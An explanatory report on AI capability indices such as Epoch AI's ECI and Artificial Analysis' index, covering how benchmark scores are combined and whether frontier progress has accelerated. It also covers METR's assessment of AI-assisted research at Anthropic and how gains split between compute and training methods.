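The two models that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150), have no intervals. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. For example, an interval of 155 to 161 means that a model is probably 5 to 11 points above GPT-5.

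Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's ECI can shift when other models get new scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, instead fits ten anchor benchmarks by themselves first and then holds them fixed, so that recent benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale. This keeps old and new models comparable as long as the anchors are sound. If models had trained on the anchor tests, the whole scale would be less reliable, so the paper repeats the calculation with a different set of anchors.

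An ECI score also has no natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats this as the downside of combining many benchmarks. A time horizon is easier to understand, but estimating one requires knowing how long the tasks take humans, and most benchmarks don't include that information.

### How long a benchmark should last

A benchmark's expected lifetime can be calculated from its slope and how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 72% and 59%.

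If a benchmark is useful while the best score is between 20% and 80%, the best model's ECI has to rise by 2.77/α points to cross that range, because the log-odds of those scores are −1.39 and 1.39. That is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. The table shows how long this takes at two growth rates.

| Growth in the best ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 5.8 years | 2.2 years |
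| 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

Faster growth alone cuts both lifetimes by more than half, so if benchmarks do saturate sooner than they used to, faster progress is a possible cause. But a steeper slope also shortens lifetimes. ARC-AGI has a shorter lifetime with growth of 6 points a year than WeirdML has with growth of 14, so lifetimes would shrink if designers began to write tests whose tasks were more alike in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore warns that a run of quickly saturated benchmarks can be misleading evidence of acceleration.

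Designers can make a benchmark last longer by starting with a harder test. If the best model scores 2% when the benchmark comes out, models need to gain another 2.5/α index points to reach 20%. At 14 points a year, this adds 2.2 years for a test with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's and 10 months for one as steep as ARC-AGI's.

### Artificial Analysis' weighted average

A plain average works if every model takes every test, and Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index this way. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026. The index has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

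| Category | Test | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across several business programs | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks on a command line | 10% |
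| Science | Terminal-Bench Science | scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | physics reasoning | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka illustrates the arithmetic with Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category, for an average of 26.0.

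AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-type rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 therefore counts as 25%. Epoch AI leaves out such tests because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

The weights in Artificial Analysis' index reflect a judgement about what matters. A 10-percentage-point gain on FrontierCode raises a model's index score by 1.5 points, while the same gain on AutomationBench raises it by 0.5. In the ECI, a test's influence depends on its slope, its noise and how close its difficulty is to the model's capability. Artificial Analysis' method is more transparent, and a company that cares mostly about coding can see which part of the index to look at.

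The Artificial Analysis index is a poor record of progress over time because its contents keep changing. Artificial Analysis used nine versions in 2026, four of which date from September. Of the ten tests in January's version, six are gone, and the other four remain only in revised or replacement versions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with a score of 51. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 60 in version 4.1. The nine-point difference reflects both a better model and a different mix of tests.

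Even a small revision to an index can change its scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one of the tests. Scores rose slightly, although the tested models had not changed.

These revisions suit an index meant to help people choose a model today, since GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro no longer separate the leading models. For comparisons across years, Artificial Analysis publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI.

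### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in April 2026 to check whether its models had begun to improve faster. It published the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports the model's abilities and risks, and still uses it in later system cards.

The calculation covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Anthropic acknowledges that only a few models and benchmarks link the two sources, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. It also treats each configuration of a model, such as with and without written reasoning, as a separate model.

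To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeats the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range is probably too narrow, because any two of the random sets share most of their benchmarks, so their results can't differ much. For a simple average, the range is about half as wide as it would be if each repeat used a new random sample of the same number of tests.

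Even so, the range for Claude Mythos Preview was wide, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic has hundreds of internal tests but found few at the level of its best model. It was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since a different but equally reasonable set could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic used the tests it already tracked routinely, which avoids picking tests to suit the result but still reflects what the company had chosen to measure. Outsiders can't check the effect of that choice because many of the tests are private.

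### Whether one number is enough

All these indices summarise a model with a single number, which works only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as strong between categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively.

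The single number also predicts benchmark scores fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Another check is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this sum, called the first component, accounts for about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights in it.

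Other studies found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

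These percentages describe much the same pattern as the correlations, though they sound more impressive. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. For 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, that is 75%. With five benchmarks, the first component would account for at least 20% even if the tests were uncorrelated.

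*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the results also depend on which models and tests a study includes. The first such analysis, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, covered 29 language models and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A correlation that low would be evidence against a single factor, but it may be very imprecise because the paper accepted correlations based on as few as five models.

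A more serious problem is that time alone can create a common factor. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, even if the tests measure largely unrelated skills. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to have higher correlations for this reason. The correlations would be better evidence of a general ability if they came from models of similar age and training compute.

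Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, but a skill that developers aren't working on would improve only in the deep one.

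Burnham finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component, which he calls "Claudiness". Models score highly on it if they are good at tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic has put a lot of work into coding agents, and the gains didn't fully carry over to mathematics.

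The statistical evidence for this second component is only borderline. Burnham also filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which may have affected the pattern. But individual benchmarks show the same specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found a similar difference using separate indices for the two fields, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

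### Putting people on the same scale

A single scale works much less well when it includes people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were models, using human scores from earlier studies. When the scale used all 38 benchmarks, it ranked average people above experts.

The odd result comes from the tests each group took. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests and visual puzzles, which are easy for them but have been hard for AI models. The method rates a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it, so these people got a lot of credit for their high scores. Experts had mostly taken scientific tests such as GPQA Diamond, which the method rates as easier because models do well on them.

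After the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people, the order became sensible. Average people had a capability of 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, and experts in the relevant field 2.54, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most groups had only two to four scores, and removing the tests people do best on also removes much of the evidence that people are still ahead.

The lab's next version rates every person and model on four abilities instead of one. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, tasks with many steps, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts left-out scores much better than the single scale does. Frontier models rate above every human group in science, but human experts are still ahead on abstract puzzles.

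Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores exist. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The lab got consistent sets only after adding assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The result is good evidence that people and AI models have different profiles of strengths, but weaker evidence that these four abilities are the right ones.

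### What the choice of tests does to the index

An index only measures the skills its benchmarks cover, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. If developers train for particular benchmarks, the inflated scores also raise the index.

The broad ranking of models seems fairly consistent across different choices of data. *Messier* (2026) built a scale from results on individual tasks, using a different mix of benchmarks and a simpler formula that gives every task the same slope. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI. The two agree closely across a wide range of models, but they could still order the top few differently.

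Similar tests can also count more than once. The ECI uses one overall score per benchmark, since results for individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty therefore doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model's capability is estimated from ten equally informative tests, nine of which give 140 and one 150. The average is 141. Splitting the tenth test in two raises it to almost 142. Including several similar mathematics contests has much the same effect, and gives extra weight to a skill that developers already train for heavily.

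Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high and also very uncertain. Suppose a model with an ECI of 130 scores 1.8% on a new test. The test could have a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 150, or a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 170, since both predict that score. A better model, with an ECI of 135, should score 4.7% in the first case and 2.9% in the second. On a 100-question test, that is a difference of about two correct answers, which chance could easily hide. But if models gain 14 ECI points a year, they would reach 50% on the test about 17 months later in the second case.

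## How fast composite indices rise and whether the rise is speeding up

The best score on the ECI rose from 126 in March 2023 to 162 in June 2026, or about 11 points a year. If it had risen steadily, it would have been about 143 at the start of September 2024, but it was actually 130. The best score has clearly risen faster since 2024 than before. It is less clear how much faster, and whether the pace picked up again in late 2025.

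### Growth rates from 2023 to 2026

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the capability of the best models grew by 0.55 units a year on its own scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a year's growth would lift a score from 50% to 63%. The paper also looked for a breakpoint, the date at which a fitted trend line changes slope, and found a 1.95-fold speed-up around April 2024. This was just under its threshold for counting a change as an acceleration.

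This was weak evidence by itself, because the method finds accelerations too easily. It raised false alarms in 38% of simulated cases.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the same change in ECI points, with growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. It compares this 90% acceleration with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons around October 2024.

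In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of by date. It fitted one straight line to the non-reasoning models that set a record for their type and another to the reasoning models that did so. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. Rates calculated from only the first and last models in each group are close to those of the fitted lines.

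| Models | First and last record | Change in ECI | Years | Points a year between the two | Points a year on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4 (Mar 2023), GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | 126.2 to 137.6 | 1.96 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-mini (Sept 2024), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 136.6 to 162.5 | 1.74 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Reasoning models also started from a higher level. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

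Claude Fable 5 still held the record, at 162.5, when Epoch AI collected these scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came close in July, with 161.6 and 161.1. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). If the trend has held, a model that set a new record on 12 November should score about 168 (90% interval 164.5 to 174.1).

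### How much depends on GPT-4

GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released after GPT-4, scored 13 points lower than GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024 by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error on either score.

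The slower trend, for non-reasoning models, depends heavily on GPT-4. A line through all ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year, but without GPT-4 it rises by 10.8. With GPT-4 excluded, reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning ones, instead of 2.2 times.

Neither figure is obviously right. No model beat GPT-4 for a year, so progress at the frontier was slow during that time. But GPT-4 was itself a big jump, and a trend that starts with it includes the pause after the jump but not the jump itself. Epoch AI's earlier analyses started with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, so they included both. That is probably one reason they put the earlier growth rate at 8 points a year, while the update puts it at 6.

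The scores also suggest that growth picked up before the first reasoning models. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than four months later, the record rose by 3.5 points, a rate of about 11 points a year. The margins of error are too wide to draw firm conclusions from two models, but this rise fits the April 2024 breakpoint better than it fits a change that began with o1 in September.

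### Epoch AI's forecasting test

A flexible curve can always fit past scores at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a good fit is poor evidence that the growth rate changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compared curves by how well they predicted scores that were not used to fit them.

The study covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a WeirdML index. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena contests. The WeirdML index is similar but uses WeirdML's set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

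Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a + bt for each group | constant within each group |
| Line with at most one breakpoint | a + bt, with a possible change of slope | may change once |
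| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion to decide whether to include a breakpoint in the third curve. The criterion adds a penalty for every constant in a curve, so a breakpoint is included only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. A breakpoint adds two constants (its date and the new slope), which means that with 25 models it has to cut the squared error by about 23%.

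Epoch AI tested the curves on the ECI by fitting them to scores up to June 2024 and comparing their predictions with later scores. It then repeated this, adding one model to the fitted data each time, until it ran out of models. The main comparison used the average size of the errors over the six months after each fit.

Comparing predictions with the next model's score can show which of two curves fits better. In an invented example, a score rises by 3 points every half-year from 120 to 132, then by 7 points every half-year to 146. A single straight line fitted to all seven scores predicts 147.3 for the next half-year, while a line through the last three predicts 153. If the next model scores 153, the single line's prediction is 5.7 points too low, and its error will grow if the faster pace continues.

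On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models' line started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study's results don't establish the growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because a straight line adds the same number of points every year while an exponential adds more each year.

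Epoch AI also checked whether the choice of best curve depended on a few data points. It removed models one at a time, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and counted a rival curve among the best if it came out best in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

The test still involves some hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its groups in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to draw a second line. The groups are also imperfect, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer within the same few months. The study is therefore good evidence that progress was faster around that time, but not of which of these changes was responsible.

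WeirdML was the exception and showed no sign of a speed-up, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

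### Claude Mythos Preview and the second speed-up

Anthropic's internal version of the index showed steady growth until Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times, if the breakpoint is at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. (These points aren't directly comparable with public ECI points.)

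At that stage, the speed-up depended heavily on one model. Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were only four or five months apart, so a single jump of about five points would be enough to raise the growth rate from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. After such a jump, growth could have returned to its old rate, much as the frontier moved slowly for a year after GPT-4.

Scores from later models can help distinguish a jump from faster growth, and METR had access to such scores, including some from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute,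 staffing and AI use.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's main result, which is that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the past year brought roughly as much progress as two years would have at the old pace. Other choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it considers the estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

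The newer scores from unreleased models don't fit a single jump at Mythos with the same growth before and after it. Someone who saw only the public models could argue for that pattern, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newer scores also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

There may have been both a jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. By this account, a jump explains roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent speed-up, and growth still became considerably faster.

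These short trends are fragile. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining models' scores rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the weaker group would soon overtake the stronger one. dprkay suggests the weaker models may be catching up by learning from Mythos, but also considers that the pattern might be noise, given the wide margins of error.

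### What METR makes of the cause

When METR included models from all developers, growth after October 2025 was only 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the comparison within Anthropic could exaggerate the speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's models the better guide.

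METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. An index alone can't support the 80% estimate because it shows only that scores rose faster, so METR had to rely on the interviews and internal data.

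Readers can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It adds that much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation, so even the full version would not have settled the matter.

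The remaining quotations show some disagreement among Anthropic's researchers. Two of the eleven METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them considers it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher favors a factor that is redacted and described only as unrelated to AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

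### One speed-up at two companies

In a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether AI's help with research caused the speed-up at all. nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice, which would have made it four times as fast as the original trend. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same large-scale training for reasoning as OpenAI's.

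The public ECI scores partly support this. The table compares each company's models before and after the supposed change.

| Company | First and last model | Change in ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (Mar 2023), GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (Sept 2024), GPT-5.5 Pro (Apr 2026) | 136.6 to 161.7 | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (Feb 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | 126.5 to 146.9 | 12.9 |
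| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22.4 |

The dates fit, but the sizes of the speed-ups are unreliable. OpenAI's looks like much more than a doubling because the first period starts after GPT-4's jump. Anthropic's depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If the last period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, growth was 16.4 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate.

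The growth rate for the whole industry is just as sensitive to the choice of dates. The record score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Dividing the same period at GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5 with almost the same score, gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, the same ratio that METR found for all developers. The public scores are therefore compatible with either no second speed-up or a moderate one.

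If nostalgebraist is right, that would also explain why METR found a smaller speed-up for all developers than for Anthropic. The all-developer data from before October 2025 already included OpenAI's fast growth from late 2024, so the increase after that date was smaller.

Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so anyone who attributes the later speed-up to training for reasoning has to explain why it took at least seven more months to appear. Anthropic may have increased that kind of training gradually. METR's own view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is consistent with this, and a late gain from reasoning could have started the acceleration even if AI's help with research now sustains it.

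### Whether the index itself could cause the speed-up

dprkay points out that indices may tend to rise in a straight line because designers build new benchmarks in response to current models. If designers always make a new test slightly harder than the best models can handle, and developers always take about a year to master it, the index could rise by about the same amount every year, even if progress on other tasks were speeding up or slowing down.

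Such a bias would be more likely to hide an acceleration than to create one. The greater worry is that developers may have begun to train more directly for the tests in the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no statistically significant sign of this, but it dates from 2025, so it can't rule out a later change.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose developers always improve their models by 12 points a year. If they release one model a year, the best public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind their latest work. If they switch to a release every three months, it is on average 1.5 points behind. The switch raises the best public score by 4.5 points on average, even though the developers are still improving their models at the same rate.

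Releases did become more frequent. No model beat GPT-4's score in the eleven months after its release, while reasoning models set 13 records in the 21 months after September 2024. To allow for this, Epoch AI also drew straight lines between successive records and compared the curves day by day, so that months with many releases didn't count for more. Its main conclusions held with this method and with three other ways of preparing the data. This deals well with frequent releases, but it can't correct for developers releasing models sooner after finishing them.

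As Lewis argues, the scores don't prove that one ECI point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points above 135 represent less improvement than points below 135, steady progress would seem to speed up when models reached 135.

But an uneven stretch of the scale should affect every developer at the same score, and OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different scores. OpenAI's growth sped up as its models moved from about 129 to 137. Anthropic's growth changed little in that range. Its models gained 12.0 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13.5 a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their growth picked up only at around 147. The comparison is rough because the margins of error are several points wide, but a single uneven stretch can't easily explain both speed-ups.

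Epoch AI built the WeirdML index with a similar statistical method, and its scores followed a straight line, so the method doesn't make every trend appear to accelerate.

METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but that is only a partial check, because they could share a distortion with the ECI.

None of these checks addresses the choice of tasks. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's test all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Lorica makes the same point about METR's assessment, because much of its evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

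Hong tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. One round of tests can't show whether progress on such work is speeding up. That would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks against the same standard.

Revenue is one measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total kept increasing. Combined growth can therefore speed up even if neither company grows faster.

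## Benchmark scores and training compute

Scores can rise faster because developers use more computing power for training or because they get more out of the same amount. METR had access to Anthropic's internal figures when it tried to separate these two causes. Most other researchers have to compare public scores with estimates of training compute.

Training compute is easy to estimate if a developer publishes the model's size and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learned from. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²², operations.

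Leading developers now rarely publish these numbers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) could find only Alan D. Thompson's estimates for the large proprietary models in their data, and they warn that these estimates are very uncertain.

It is also hard to separate the effects of compute and better training methods, because compute has grown as methods have improved. If every new model had ten times the compute of the last one and a better training method too, researchers could not determine statistically which had raised the scores. They therefore look for exceptions, such as families of models that a developer trained the same way but in different sizes.

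### Predicting scores from compute and from other scores

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, and about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Average scores are easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel out.

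Owen combined models from different families, although some families use compute more efficiently than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to account for those differences. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. Base models are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

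Three weighted sums of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the test scores. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

Within each model family, the first sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The lines differed between families, so compute alone poorly predicts how a model from an unfamiliar family will perform. But a model's scores on a few ordinary tests can be used to place it on the common scale, and a curve fitted to other models then predicts its score on a harder test.

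Ruan and colleagues checked this by fitting their curves to weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones. For most of the work, they used 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 to predict the results of the other 30. The method accurately predicted scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and was much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. It also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks. In May 2024 they published predictions for future models, and that September they found that these also held for 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1.

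The GPT-4 result is only partly a forecast, because it used GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, HumanEval and other tests. Anyone forecasting before GPT-4 existed would have had to predict those scores first.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* objects that the main component mostly reflects a model's size, not an ability. It proposes a method in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This method predicted scores on left-out tasks more accurately. The objection matters most for interpreting the main component as general capability, since a measure of size can still be useful for predicting scores.

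### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates compute to a model's capability on its composite scale instead of to individual scores:

C = k · log(compute) + b

C is capability and log is the natural logarithm. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. To keep b the same, the paper estimates k within families of models trained in the same way. Only three families, with four models each, had enough data. The estimates of k were 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

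With the average value of k, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in the paper's data, so a tenfold increase in compute equaled about eight months of progress. The lowest k gives six months, and the highest gives ten.

Fitting one line to all the models with known compute gives a k of 0.22, higher than in any of the three families. This would be expected if newer models have both more compute and better methods, because the k from a single line would then include some of the benefit of the methods as well as that of compute.

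The share of a capability gain credited to better methods depends heavily on k, which is uncertain. Suppose a new model is 0.55 units more capable than one from a year earlier and used four times the compute. The table splits this gain between compute and better methods for three values of k. Its last column shows how many times more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model.

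| k | Gain from compute | Gain from better methods | Extra compute needed with the old methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 4 times |
| 0.168 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7 times |
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 25 times |

The gain from methods changes by less than half, but the last column changes about sixfold. When k is low, methods account for more of the gain, and producing the same gain also takes more compute.

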